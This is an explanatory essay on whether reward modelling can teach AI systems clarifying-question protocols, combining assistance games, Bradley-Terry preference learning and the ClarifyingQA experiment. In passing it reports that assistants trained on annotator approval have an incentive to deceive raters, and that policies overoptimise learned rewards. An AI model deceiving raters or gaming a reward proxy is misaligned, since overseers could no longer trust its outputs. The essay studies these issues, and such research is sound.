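# Can reward modelling teach AI systems assistance-style interaction protocols for recursive oversight?

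## Reward models, assistance and interaction protocols

Reward modelling trains an AI system on people's judgements of its work. People compare outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first system then learns to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Chatbot developers use the method to make language models more helpful or less harmful, but most of this work scores a single reply to a single message. It is less clear whether the method can teach a system to hold a useful exchange, in which it notices that a request is ambiguous, asks about it, waits for the answer, acts on it, and follows a stated set of rules throughout. This matters beyond chatbots because several proposals for supervising very capable AI systems rely on structured conversations between people and AI systems.

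### Training on a learned score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the usual pipeline into three steps. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on example conversations until it follows requests. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they use reinforcement learning (training by trial and score) to shift the language model towards replies that the reward model rates highly. The language model trained in this last step is the policy, a rule that picks the next message or action based on the conversation so far.

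To fit the reward model, developers take a prompt $x$, sample two replies to it, and ask a person which is better. Call the chosen reply $y_c$ and the rejected one $y_r$. The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal reading of the prompt and reply into one number, $r_\phi(y \mid x)$, where $\phi$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, connects these numbers to the person's choice:

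$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(y_c \mid x) - r_\phi(y_r \mid x)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts $\phi$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising this loss over all the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(y_c \mid x) - r_\phi(y_r \mid x)\big)$$

If both replies get the same score, the predicted probability of the person's choice is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If the chosen reply leads by 2 points, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13, and training raises its score relative to the other reply's.

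The formula uses only the difference between scores. Lambert points out that adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. When every comparison is between two replies to the same prompt, the data also don't determine how a good clarifying question in one conversation should rank against a good answer in another. The formula doesn't specify whether $y$ is one message or a whole conversation. It also treats each choice as a noisy reading of some fixed underlying quality, which is a convenient simplification of how people judge. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) list the search for a better model of human judgement among the open questions in their research agenda, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*.

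In the reinforcement learning step the policy writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of the replies that scored well. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a constraint that normally accompanies this: the policy must stay close to the model it started from, so that its language does not drift. A common way to write the objective is

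$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(y \mid x)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_0$ is the starting model, KL measures how far the policy's distribution over replies has moved, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. On this account, training mostly redistributes probability among things the starting model could already produce. That matters for teaching a protocol. If the starting model almost never asks a question and waits, the score will seldom have an instance to reward.

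*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, is a recent example of the last step. The policy writes its own replies to prompts from HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preference data. Each reply's reward is its score from an existing open reward model, minus a penalty that grows with length. This training does not use the collection's human preference labels. The recipe's stated aim is good "final responses". Other abilities, most visibly coding, got noticeably worse during training on the unfiltered prompts.

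Lambert describes the learned reward as at best a proxy for what people want. If training optimises it too heavily, the score keeps rising while true quality falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

### The assistance game

A different line of research starts from the conversation partner. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined a game for two players, a human $\mathbf{H}$ and a robot $\mathbf{R}$, that later authors call an assistance game. It has these parts:

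- a set of world states $\mathcal{S}$, and a set of actions for each player, $\mathcal{A}^{\mathbf{H}}$ and $\mathcal{A}^{\mathbf{R}}$
- a transition rule $T$ that gives the probability of the next state from the current state and both actions
- a set $\Theta$ of possible reward parameters, and a reward function $R(s, a^{\mathbf{H}}, a^{\mathbf{R}}; \theta)$
- a starting distribution $P_0$ over states and parameters, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count

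Play begins with a random draw of a state and a parameter $\theta$. The human sees $\theta$ and the robot does not, though both know how likely each value was beforehand. At every step both players act, each sees what the other did, and both receive the same reward. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, write the quantity that the pair tries to maximise as

$$J = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T \,\big]$$

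where $r_t$ is the reward that both players receive at step $t$, and $T$ here stands for the number of steps. The human's policy takes $\theta$ as an input. The assistant's policy takes only the history of states and actions. In a text conversation the state is the transcript, the actions are messages, and $\theta$ is the user's intent, that is, what the person actually wants.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a small example in which a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1. The human makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.51 and the robot starts with a uniform prior over its value. A human who ignores the robot makes two paperclips, because they are worth slightly more. The robot infers only that $\theta$ is above one half and makes 90 paperclips,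 so the pair earns 92 × 0.51, or 46.9. If the human instead makes one of each to signal near-indifference, and the robot interprets it that way, the robot makes 50 of each and the pair earns 51. The human's own items are worth 0.02 less, but the pair's total rises by about 4.

The reward in an assistance game has no term for teaching or learning, but both players benefit from them because they share the reward and only one of them knows what it is. This effect also appears in trained systems. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) cites work by Woodward and colleagues in which neural networks trained on an assistance game learned to seek information and answer questions.

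*Assistance with large language models* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and Krueger, 2022) contrasts assistance games with reward modelling. The standard pipeline first learns a reward model of what people want, then optimises a policy against it. In an assistance game, asking the person a question is one of the policy's possible actions, so a single policy can learn about preferences and act on them in whatever order works best. It has reason to ask only about preferences that bear on the current task. The assistant also has to work out what its current user wants, whereas a reward model summarises judgements collected from many annotators before the conversation starts.

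Laidlaw and colleagues go further and argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback discourages clarifying questions, because it trains for highly rated single-turn replies and a question on its own doesn't give the user an answer. This is a good objection to the usual practice but a weaker one to reward modelling itself, since developers can also use the Bradley-Terry loss to compare whole conversations.

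To compute a good assistant policy in an assistance game, developers need a plausible distribution over what people might want and a model of how people act on those wants. Errors in either carry over to the assistant. The computation is also hard, although Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the two-player problem reduces to a one-player problem under uncertainty, in which the assistant can forget everything about the past except its current beliefs about $\theta$. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues present what they describe as the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a repeated version of the game.

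### Interaction protocols

An interaction protocol is a stated set of rules for who says what, when and in what form, in an exchange between a person and an AI system or between AI systems.

A clarifying exchange is a simple interaction protocol. The assistant answers at once if a request has one plausible meaning. Otherwise it asks one question, waits, and answers in light of the reply. For example, Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave their annotators the question "How old is Harry Potter?", which might refer to the character when he starts school, the character at the end of the last book, the first film or the first book.

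Debate has more rules. Two AI systems defend opposing answers to a question and may not switch sides. They take turns for a fixed number of rounds, and each can read what the other has written. A judge then reads the transcript and picks a winner.

Every chat model already follows a simple protocol. Developers wrap each message in a chat template that marks the speaker's role, and the template code typically rejects conversations in which user and assistant don't alternate. Lambert reports that models trained on this format follow it with perfect consistency. This is encouraging for turn order, which is the easy part. A short program can check whether a system asked one question and then stopped, but it takes judgement to decide whether the request needed a question and whether the system asked the right one.

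A system can also follow a protocol without assisting the person it interacts with. In an assistance game, designers specify the shared reward, and useful conversational habits follow from it if the solution is good, whereas a protocol's designers specify the habits directly, for whatever purpose they have in mind. A debater assigned the wrong side of a question follows its protocol by arguing for an answer the judge should reject. The debater isn't assisting the judge in the assistance-game sense, although the debate as a whole may do so.

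### Recursive oversight

Human comparisons can guide training only while people can tell which output is better. Recursive oversight proposals aim to extend supervision beyond that point by having people supervise a stronger AI system with help from AI systems that were themselves trained under supervision. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposes recursive reward modelling, in which the helpers summarise large amounts of material, supply background or solve sub-problems while a person judges the next system's work. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018) describes iterated amplification, in which a new model learns from a person working with several copies of the current one. Debate is a third proposal. All of them require that judging the work with help be easier than doing the task. They also require the helpers to behave in a particular way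 towards the person, but little has been written about this. Anwar and colleagues complain that such proposals are fuzzy and often leave important technical details unspecified.

### Where the question comes from

The idea of combining these threads goes back to a 2022 workshop paper by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, who fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-3 on recorded dialogues to ask for clarification of vague questions and answer clear ones. They suggested that their approach could teach "any interaction protocol between the AI and the human", and that it was worth looking for protocols that are easy to learn robustly and could "bootstrap" further alignment. They also proposed training a reward model to rank observed interactions by how well the system elicits and satisfies human preferences, then fine-tuning a language model against it.

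These suggestions make separate claims. The remark about any protocol concerns imitation, meaning copying recorded human behaviour. It is plausible almost by construction, since copying a behaviour doesn't depend on what the behaviour is for. The proposal to use a reward model concerns only assistance. The suggestions also leave out how bootstrapping would work. The natural reading is that a modest behaviour that is learned reliably helps supervise the training of a more capable system, and that developers then repeat the step.

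They saw a weakness in imitation that explains the interest in reward modelling. Copying human assistants avoids the need to specify a distribution over what users want or to model how they behave, but it leaves those assistants to decide how to help, and the trained system picks up their biases. A reward model might let a system do better than the people it first copied, though it would then depend on the people who judge its behaviour instead of those who demonstrate.

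Whether reward modelling can do all this breaks into three questions, and a yes to one does not settle the others.

In assistance, the person's intent is hidden from the policy, which should ask a question when the answer would change what it does, and then use the answer. Whether reward modelling can teach this depends largely on whether the score covers what happens after the question and whether the judge knows what the user wanted.

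**Can reward modelling instil an arbitrary stated protocol?** Comparisons record what judges prefer, which may differ from what a protocol requires. An annotator who prefers a quick answer will mark down a question the protocol requires, unless instructed to judge by the protocol. The policy would also have to follow the protocol on unfamiliar topics, late in long conversations, and where breaking it would earn a higher score.

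**Would either help oversight?** Asking users sensible questions about their wishes does not show that a system can help a judge reach correct verdicts on work the judge could not assess alone. Users know the answers to those questions, but the judge doesn't know the correct verdict and has to rely on the system for part of it.

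## Choosing what the reward model scores

A reward model can score one message or a whole conversation, and the choice affects whether clarifying questions are rewarded. A clarifying question is valuable because it leads to a better answer later, so a model that scores only the first reply must either omit that value or predict it.

### A request with two meanings

One of the example requests that Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave their annotators is "When were computers invented?" The user may want the date of the first working computer or of the theoretical concept. Suppose that 70% of the people who ask this want the first date and 30% want the second. A correct answer scores 1 for the user and a wrong one 0, and having to reply to a question first subtracts 0.1. The assistant has all of this information except which date its user wants.

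| What the assistant does | User wants the machine (70%) | User wants the concept (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the machine's date | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Gives the concept's date | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Asks, then gives the right date | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Asking scores 0.2 higher on average than the best guess. If the penalty for asking were 0.3, both would average 0.7. In general, asking scores higher when the best guess's probability of being right is less than one minus the penalty.

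Now suppose each user scores only the first reply. If the machine guesses a date, most users give it 1 and the rest give it 0, an average of 0.7. If it asks a clarifying question, users give it −0.1 because the reply contains no date. A policy trained on these scores learns to guess. Laidlaw and colleagues criticize single-turn ratings for discouraging clarifying questions in this way.

A more patient user might look ahead and give the question 0.9, expecting the right date to follow. That score is a forecast of the policy's next message, and the policy changes during training. Suppose that after asking, the policy always gives the right date to users who want the machine, but gives it to users who want the concept only a fraction $q$ of the time. Asking is then worth $0.6 + 0.3q$ on average, which beats guessing only if $q$ is above one third. A score given to the question therefore goes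 out of date as the policy improves. Scoring the finished conversation avoids this problem because there is no next message to forecast.

### Why scoring finished conversations can work

Let $p(\theta)$ be the share of users with intent $\theta$. A conversation $\tau$ consists of the user's messages $m_1, \dots, m_n$ and the policy's messages $a_1, \dots, a_n$, in alternation. Write $c_t$ for everything said before the user's message $m_t$. The user chooses each message in light of the conversation and the intent, with probability $p_{\mathbf{H}}(m_t \mid c_t, \theta)$. The policy has only the conversation to go on. The probability that a user with intent $\theta$ turns up and has conversation $\tau$ with policy $\pi$ is therefore

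$$P_\pi(\tau, \theta) = p(\theta) \prod_{t=1}^{n} p_{\mathbf{H}}(m_t \mid c_t, \theta)\; \pi(a_t \mid c_t, m_t)$$

At the end the user, who knows $\theta$, gives the conversation a numerical score $U(\tau, \theta)$. Developers train a reward model to predict these scores from transcripts alone, by minimising the squared error. The best possible prediction for a transcript is the average score of the users who could have produced it:

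$$r^*(\tau) = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid \tau)\, U(\tau, \theta)$$

In the example, the transcript with an immediate machine date gets 0.7 because 70% of the users in such transcripts score it 1. Each transcript with a question and the right answer gets 0.9.

By Bayes' rule, the probability of an intent given the transcript is

$$P(\theta \mid \tau) = \frac{p(\theta) \prod_t p_{\mathbf{H}}(m_t \mid c_t, \theta)\, \pi(a_t \mid c_t, m_t)}{\sum_{\theta'} p(\theta') \prod_t p_{\mathbf{H}}(m_t \mid c_t, \theta')\, \pi(a_t \mid c_t, m_t)} = \frac{p(\theta) \prod_t p_{\mathbf{H}}(m_t \mid c_t, \theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} p(\theta') \prod_t p_{\mathbf{H}}(m_t \mid c_t, \theta')}$$

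The policy's probabilities cancel because they don't depend on $\theta$ and so appear as the same factor in the numerator and in every term of the denominator. The inference from a transcript to the user's intent therefore depends on how users behave, not on which policy they were talking to. This matters because developers fit the reward model to conversations with an early policy and then use it to train a different one. If the model is accurate, it stays accurate for the new policy.

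Averaging the learned score over the conversations of any policy $\pi$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\big[r^*(\tau)\big] = \sum_\tau P_\pi(\tau) \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid \tau)\, U(\tau, \theta) = \sum_{\tau, \theta} P_\pi(\tau, \theta)\, U(\tau, \theta)$$

The right-hand side is the average score that users give the policy. If $U$ is the discounted sum of rewards, this average is also the objective $J$ of the assistance game. A policy that maximises the learned score therefore maximises the same quantity as the assistant in an assistance game, and it will ask a question exactly when asking raises that average score.

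Krasheninnikov and colleagues claimed something close to this in a risk assessment at the end of their 2022 paper, writing that "exact equivalence to assistance in dialogue POMDPs is trivial to show". (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the decision-maker can't see the whole situation, in this case the user's intent.) They gave no proof. The algebra is short, but the equivalence covers only the assistant's half of the game. In the full game the human may also change strategy, like the human who makes one paperclip and one staple as a signal. Here users behave as they already do, and the assistant finds the best response.

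The result also rests on several conditions, and some are hard to meet.

Users have to score on roughly the same scale. If the minority who want the concept use a scale of 0 to 10 and everyone else uses 0 to 1, the minority's wishes count ten times as much as they should.

Users also have to recognise a good answer. Someone who asks when computers were invented knows which event they mean but probably doesn't know its date. The derivation holds for any rating the user gives, so the policy maximises expected ratings, including mistaken ones. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that annotators sometimes approve of unhelpful behaviour, which gives an assistant an incentive to deceive them. Scoring the whole conversation doesn't remove that incentive.

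The people or simulators playing the user in training need to have the same mix of goals as real users and reply in the same way. Suppose a quarter of real users leave when the assistant asks them something, and those conversations score −0.1. Asking then scores 0.65 on average, slightly worse than guessing. A policy trained with simulated users that always reply would learn to ask anyway.

The policy must not have information about the user that the reward model lacks. An assistant with a memory of earlier chats might know that this user is a historian of mathematics and so be right to give the concept's date at once. A reward model that reads only the current transcript would score that reply 0.3, the average over all users, so training would discourage a good decision. Giving the reward model the same memory fixes this.

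The hardest condition to meet is that the reward model must be accurate on the conversations the policy reaches during training. If the starting model almost never asks a question, the reward model has few such conversations to learn from and has to extrapolate when it scores them. Training then pushes the policy towards whichever transcripts the reward model overrates. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model limits this, but it also limits good changes. The optimal policy under that penalty multiplies the starting odds of asking by $e^{0.2/\beta}$, where 0.2 is the advantage of asking in the example. If the starting model asks 1% of the time and $\beta$ is 0.1, the trained policy asks only about 7% of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.02 it asks more than 99% of the time, but the penalty then does little to stop the policy from exploiting the reward model's errors.

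### The case for assistance over reward learning

The equivalence may look surprising, since the best-known comparison of the two frameworks is titled *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). Its first author, the AI researcher Rohin Shah, explained the argument on the podcast TalkRL. He compares assistance, in which a single policy learns about the person as it acts, with what he calls reward learning, in which one module estimates what the person wants and another acts on that estimate. The estimate can be a probability distribution over possible wants, in which case the acting module maximises the expected reward.

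Shah and colleagues showed that reward learning is equivalent to a restricted form of assistance, which they call two-phase communicative assistance. The system communicates with the person in the first phase and acts in the second, when it can no longer ask questions. Removing a restriction can't make the best achievable result worse, so an optimal assistant does at least as well as an optimal reward learner. Laidlaw and colleagues credit the same paper with showing that finding the best response to a fixed human policy is a single-agent POMDP, the problem the trained policy faces in the derivation above.

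Shah gave three examples of what the restriction rules out. In one, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who can't be reached at the office, and it doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. The crust is the same for all three fillings. An assistive robot makes the crust, waits for Alice to come home, asks which filling she wants and finishes the pie. A two-phase robot can't form that plan, because it involves asking a question partway through the work.

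His next example concerns which questions are worth asking. A household robot trying to learn all of a person's preferences might sensibly ask when they like to eat dinner, but it might also ask what colour they would paint the house, or where they would want to hide if aliens arrived from Mars. Only a system that knows what it is likely to do next can tell which answers it will need. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022), which proposes assistants that advise people on a series of decisions, cites Shah and colleagues for this point.

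An assistive system can also learn from what a person does while it is helping them. Shah describes a robot that starts with the dirty dishes, notices the person gathering ingredients for a pie, and fetches a mixing bowl and an egg beater. A reward learner could watch a whole baking session and help next time, but it couldn't learn and help within the same session.

These results concern optimal behaviour. Shah says the paper is only about whether people would want an optimal agent, not how to obtain one in practice. The examples also concern what a system does once it is working with someone. Shah separates that from how developers train it, and says that learning from human feedback can produce a system of either design.

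This distinction answers the objection as it applies to reward modelling. The two phases of the usual pipeline are both phases of training. A reward model for finished conversations predicts how satisfied a user would be with a given exchange. It doesn't estimate what the current user wants, and it plays no part in the exchange itself. The policy still has to find out what its user wants, and it can do so at any point. For example, it could draft the parts of a letter that don't depend on the recipient, then ask who the recipient is, much as the robot makes the crust before asking about the filling. A reward model that scores the whole conversation can reward that order of work.

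### Replacing scores with comparisons

Developers collect comparisons more often than numerical scores, and the reward model that Krasheninnikov and colleagues proposed would rank interactions. The derivation above assumes numerical scores, and using comparisons instead can change the result.

Suppose users know what they want and compare two first replies to the computer question, the machine's date and the clarifying question. The 70% who want the machine prefer its date, which is worth 1 to them against 0.9. The other 30% prefer the question. Bradley-Terry looks for a gap between the two scores that predicts a 70% win rate:

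$$\sigma(r_{\text{guess}} - r_{\text{ask}}) = 0.7 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r_{\text{guess}} - r_{\text{ask}} = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85$$

The reward model scores guessing above asking, although asking is better by 0.2 on average. Guessing is better by 0.1 for each majority user and worse by 0.9 for each minority user, but every comparison counts equally, regardless of the size of the difference. If the penalty for asking were only 0.01, the fitted gap between the two scores would still be 0.85.

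The bias can also go the other way. With these raters, the question beats the best guess whenever that guess has less than an even chance of being right, regardless of the penalty for asking. If "How old is Harry Potter?" has four equally likely meanings, three quarters of users prefer the question to any given answer, and Bradley-Terry scores the question $\ln 3$, about 1.1, higher than each answer. Asking is the right choice if the penalty is 0.1. If the penalty were 0.8, asking would be worth 0.2 and a guess 0.25, but the comparisons would still favour asking.

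Raters who don't know the user's intent might do better here. An annotator who understands that the request is ambiguous and weighs the chances well would choose the question, which is worth 0.9 on average against 0.7. A user who already knows which date they want has no reason to weigh those chances. With such raters, though, the reward model would reflect annotators' guesses about what users want instead of what users actually want.

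Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analysed the general problem of what they call hidden context, which is any information that affects people's judgements but isn't an input to the reward model. It includes differences between annotators, differences in the instructions they followed, and things the annotator can see but the AI system can't, such as the user's intent.

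They proved that Bradley-Terry training with hidden context ranks alternatives by their Borda count, named after a voting rule. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of alternatives and $p(a,b)$ the share of comparisons in which $a$ beats $b$, averaged over the hidden context. Then

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a, b)$$

and the learned score of $a$ exceeds that of $b$ exactly when $\mathrm{BC}(a)$ exceeds $\mathrm{BC}(b)$. The reason lies in the loss function. At its minimum, apart from a small correction for a penalty on large scores, the total wins that the model predicts for each alternative match the wins it actually had. An alternative with more wins must therefore have a higher score. The theorem assumes unlimited data, evenly spread comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to fit any scores.

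The three possible first replies to the computer question have Borda counts of about 0.63 for the machine's date, 0.50 for the clarifying question and 0.37 for the concept's date, if each reply counts as winning half the time against itself. Their average values to users are 0.7, 0.9 and 0.3, so the Borda ranking puts the machine's date first when the clarifying question is the better reply.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the same effect with a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users come from high-income families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. A minority need the information badly. Training on comparisons teaches the chatbot to leave it out, although including it has the higher average value.

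Preference learning ranks the alternatives correctly, by their average value, if hidden context adds independent noise of the same kind to each one and the noise has a reasonably ordinary distribution. Clarifying questions don't meet these conditions. The value of a guess varies between 0 and 1 depending on the user, while asking is useful because its value is 0.9 for everyone.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always recover the ordering by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited samples from raters who consistently pick the alternative they value more. In the computer question, 70% of users prefer the machine's date to being asked, whether the clarifying question reduces the value to the user by 0.1 or 0.4. The comparisons are therefore identical, but the assistant should ask in the first case and guess in the second. Numerical scores avoid the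 problem, because fitting them by least squares recovers the average value.

Multi-turn data alone doesn't help. The examples in HH-RLHF are conversations, but annotators compared two versions of the assistant's final reply, so each judgement covers one message. Comparing finished conversations lets raters judge the whole interaction, but whether that solves the problem depends on how they make mistakes.

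Suppose a user compares an immediate answer giving the machine's date with a conversation that includes a clarifying question and ends with the right date for that user. The standard assumption is that people err more often when two options are close in value, and choose the better one with probability $\sigma(k\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in value and $k$ sets how reliably they choose the better option. With $k = 1$, users who want the machine prefer the immediate answer 52% of the time, and users who want the concept prefer the clarified conversation 71% of the time. The reward model can tell the two kinds of user apart because the transcripts with a question contain the user's reply. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to these win rates recovers the value differences of 0.1 and 0.9.

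Only the gaps between scores matter, so we can set the score for giving the machine's date immediately at 0.7. The clarified conversations then score 0.6 for a user who wanted the machine and 1.6 for one who wanted the concept. The policy can't choose its users, so its expected score for clarifying is the average over the 70% who wanted the machine and the 30% who wanted the concept. That average is 0.9, the same as numerical scoring would give. The mistakes provide the information about size that the votes lack, and the policy learns to ask because 0.9 is higher than 0.7.

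Now suppose raters never make mistakes. Users who want the machine always prefer the immediate answer, and users who want the concept always prefer the clarified conversation. A Bradley-Terry model can always lower its loss further by widening both score gaps, so their sizes depend on when training stops or how strongly it penalises large scores. If both gaps end up at some size $G$, asking scores $0.7 \times (-G) + 0.3 \times G = -0.4G$ relative to guessing. The policy therefore guesses, even though the reward model compared finished conversations. Without rater mistakes, the comparisons contain no evidence of how much each choice matters.

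Real raters fall somewhere in between, and even helpful errors don't recover everything. When neither transcript gives any sign of the user's intent, as with the two immediate answers, the reward model is trained on a mix of comparisons from users who disagree. With $k = 1$ it learns a gap of 0.37, while the true difference in averages is 0.40. With $k = 10$ it learns a gap of about 0.85, while the true difference is 4.0 on the same scale.

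Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a partial remedy called distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each alternative instead of one score. They tested it on HH-RLHF, in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the reward model which was which. On prompts written to trick chatbots into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model preferred a harmful reply to a safe one 25.1% of the time. One version of their model did so 13.4% of the time when they used the low end of its range as the score. It predicted which reply annotators found more helpful with 66.2% accuracy, against 68.2% for the ordinary model.

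A pessimistic score could favour clarifying questions in the same way, since a guess sometimes fails completely and a well-handled question doesn't. The experiment doesn't test this. The method also treats the values of two alternatives as independent, although if a user wants the machine's date, one answer is right and the other is wrong. When two sets of users would produce identical comparisons, a predicted range can't show how strong their preferences are. Developers who can get numerical scores from users at the end of a conversation have a more direct way to teach an assistant when a question is worth asking.

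## Starting from recorded human assistants

Reward modelling has few questions to reward if the starting model almost never asks one. Developers usually get round this by first training the model to imitate recorded conversations, which is also called behaviour cloning. *RAC* (2026), a system that writes clarifying questions for search, first trains a language model to reproduce example questions, then trains it further on preferences. Imitation is also the baseline for reward modelling, since developers have little reason to collect judgements if imitation works as well.

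### The 2022 experiment

Krasheninnikov and colleagues built their dataset, ClarifyingQA, from AmbigQA, an earlier dataset of 4,749 ambiguous questions. For each one, AmbigQA lists several clear questions the person might have meant, along with their answers. There are 14,082 clear questions in all.

Labellers took 611 of the vague questions and wrote one clarifying question for each, plus a reply for every listed meaning. The instructions described a dialogue between Alice, who has asked something vague, and her assistant Bob. The same labeller wrote both parts. Adding the answers from AmbigQA gave 1,771 four-turn dialogues, each with a vague question, a clarifying question, a reply and an answer.

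The team then fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on three kinds of example:

- 12,311 clear questions, each followed by "A:" and the answer
- 611 vague questions, each followed by "Clarifying Q:" and the labeller's question
- 1,771 dialogues up to Alice's reply, each followed by "A:" and the answer

New questions have the same format whether they are clear or vague, so the model decides whether to answer or ask for clarification by writing "A:" or "Clarifying Q:". For comparison, the team fine-tuned another copy of GPT-3 to answer all 14,082 clear questions directly.

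In the test, another copy of GPT-3, fine-tuned on the labellers' replies, played the user instead of a real person. Its prompt included the clear question the user was supposed to have in mind. The score is the share of final answers that exactly match an accepted answer, ignoring capitals and punctuation. The models had no documents to consult, which partly explains the low scores.

| Model | Vague questions | Clear questions | Whole test set |
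|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, always answers | 0.140 | 0.244 | 0.186 |
| Assistance model | 0.161 | 0.242 | 0.203 |
| Assistance model, forced to answer | 0.134 | 0.244 | 0.184 |
| Assistance model, forced to ask | 0.166 | 0.205 | 0.191 |
| Assistance model, balanced training data | 0.131 | 0.167 | 0.150 |

The assistance model did better than the baseline on vague questions and about as well on clear ones. Its gain closed only about a fifth of the gap between scores on vague and clear questions. A reply should supply most of what a vague question leaves out, so most of that gap should have closed.

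The forced tests are better evidence that the clarifying questions helped. The team added "A:" or "Clarifying Q:" to the prompt to make the same model answer or ask. On vague questions, it scored 0.134 when it had to answer and 0.166 when it had to ask. Both scores come from one set of weights, so fine-tuning on different data can't explain the difference.

Forcing the model to ask clarifying questions when the original question was already clear lowered its score from 0.244 to 0.205. Krasheninnikov and colleagues attribute the drop to the simulated user, although the model had also never seen a clarifying question follow a clear one in training.

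### How large the gain is

To check robustness, the team drew vague questions at random with replacement, drew one clear meaning for each, computed the score, and repeated this 10,000 times. The standard deviation of the scores was about 0.01. They reported a confidence interval of around 0.0002, which would make a gain of 0.021 overwhelming. The interval appears to come from this calculation:

$$\frac{2 \times 0.01}{\sqrt{10{,}000}} = 0.0002$$

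This measures how precisely the 10,000 repeats pin down their own average. Running the computer for longer would shrink it further without adding a single test question. The sampling error of the score is the standard deviation itself, 0.01, which is also what theory predicts for 1,172 vague questions and a success rate of about 15%:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{1172}} \approx 0.010$$

The gain on vague questions is therefore about two standard errors of a single score. If the two models' errors were independent, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of 0.014, and the gain would be only 1.5 times that. Some of the error probably cancels because both models answered the same questions, but the paper gives no interval for the difference. The procedure also ignores variation between fine-tuning runs. The gain is probably real, but it is small and comes from one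 experiment.

Better clarifying exchanges can improve accuracy much more. In *Clarify When Necessary*, Zhang and Choi (2025) gave GPT-3 a clarifying question and reply written by another model that could see all the listed meanings. Accuracy on AmbigQA rose from 22.7% to 40.8% when every meaning counted equally, and from 51.8% to 61.8% when they sampled meanings to reflect what people probably intended. The 2022 test drew meanings at random from the list, which gave rare meanings more weight than they would have among real users and probably overstated the benefit of clarification.

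### What the examples teach

The assistance model asked about only 1.2% of clear questions but failed to ask about 44.6% of vague ones. (The paper calls the second figure a false omission rate, which normally means the share of direct answers that went to vague questions, but describes it as the share of vague questions left unclarified.)

The training data help explain this. Of the opening questions, 12,311 led to an answer and 611 to a clarifying question, a ratio of about 20 to 1. By Bayes' rule, a model that has learned these proportions will favour asking only if a question looks at least 20 times more typical of the vague group than of the clear one. AmbigQA's ambiguities are often subtle, so many vague questions won't reach that level. The proportions were also far from those in the source data. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) drew 1,000 AmbigQA questions at random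 and found 575 labelled ambiguous.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues then trained a model on a balanced set of 611 clarifying questions and 611 direct answers. It failed to ask about just 7.1% of vague questions and asked needlessly about 12.2% of clear ones, but its accuracy on the whole test set fell to 0.15, well below the baseline. Needless questions can't explain most of that drop, since forcing the original model to ask about every clear question lowered accuracy by less than 0.04, whereas the balanced model lost 0.075 on clear questions. The more likely cause is the removal of 11,700 examples of answering questions. Repeating the clarifying examples would have balanced the data without removing any answers, but they didn't try it.

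The mix matters less when the input makes the ambiguity obvious. In *Clarification Is Not Enough*, Su and Healey (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on conversations about company accounts. They added three synthetic turns to each training dialogue and varied the share of those turns that contained a clarifying question from 10% to 90%. The Llama model asked for clarification on 75% to 80% of ambiguous turns across this range, with no clear trend. A typical ambiguous question in this data asks for net sales without naming a year, beside a table that covers two years. The original dialogues stayed in the training set, which would have reduced the effect of changing the synthetic turns.

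A model that copies human assistants also copies their judgement, but in ClarifyingQA that judgement was limited. The labellers never decided whether to ask, because AmbigQA had already marked each question as vague. They could also see the possible meanings when they wrote Bob's question, but the model can't. The model therefore learned when to ask from AmbigQA's annotators.

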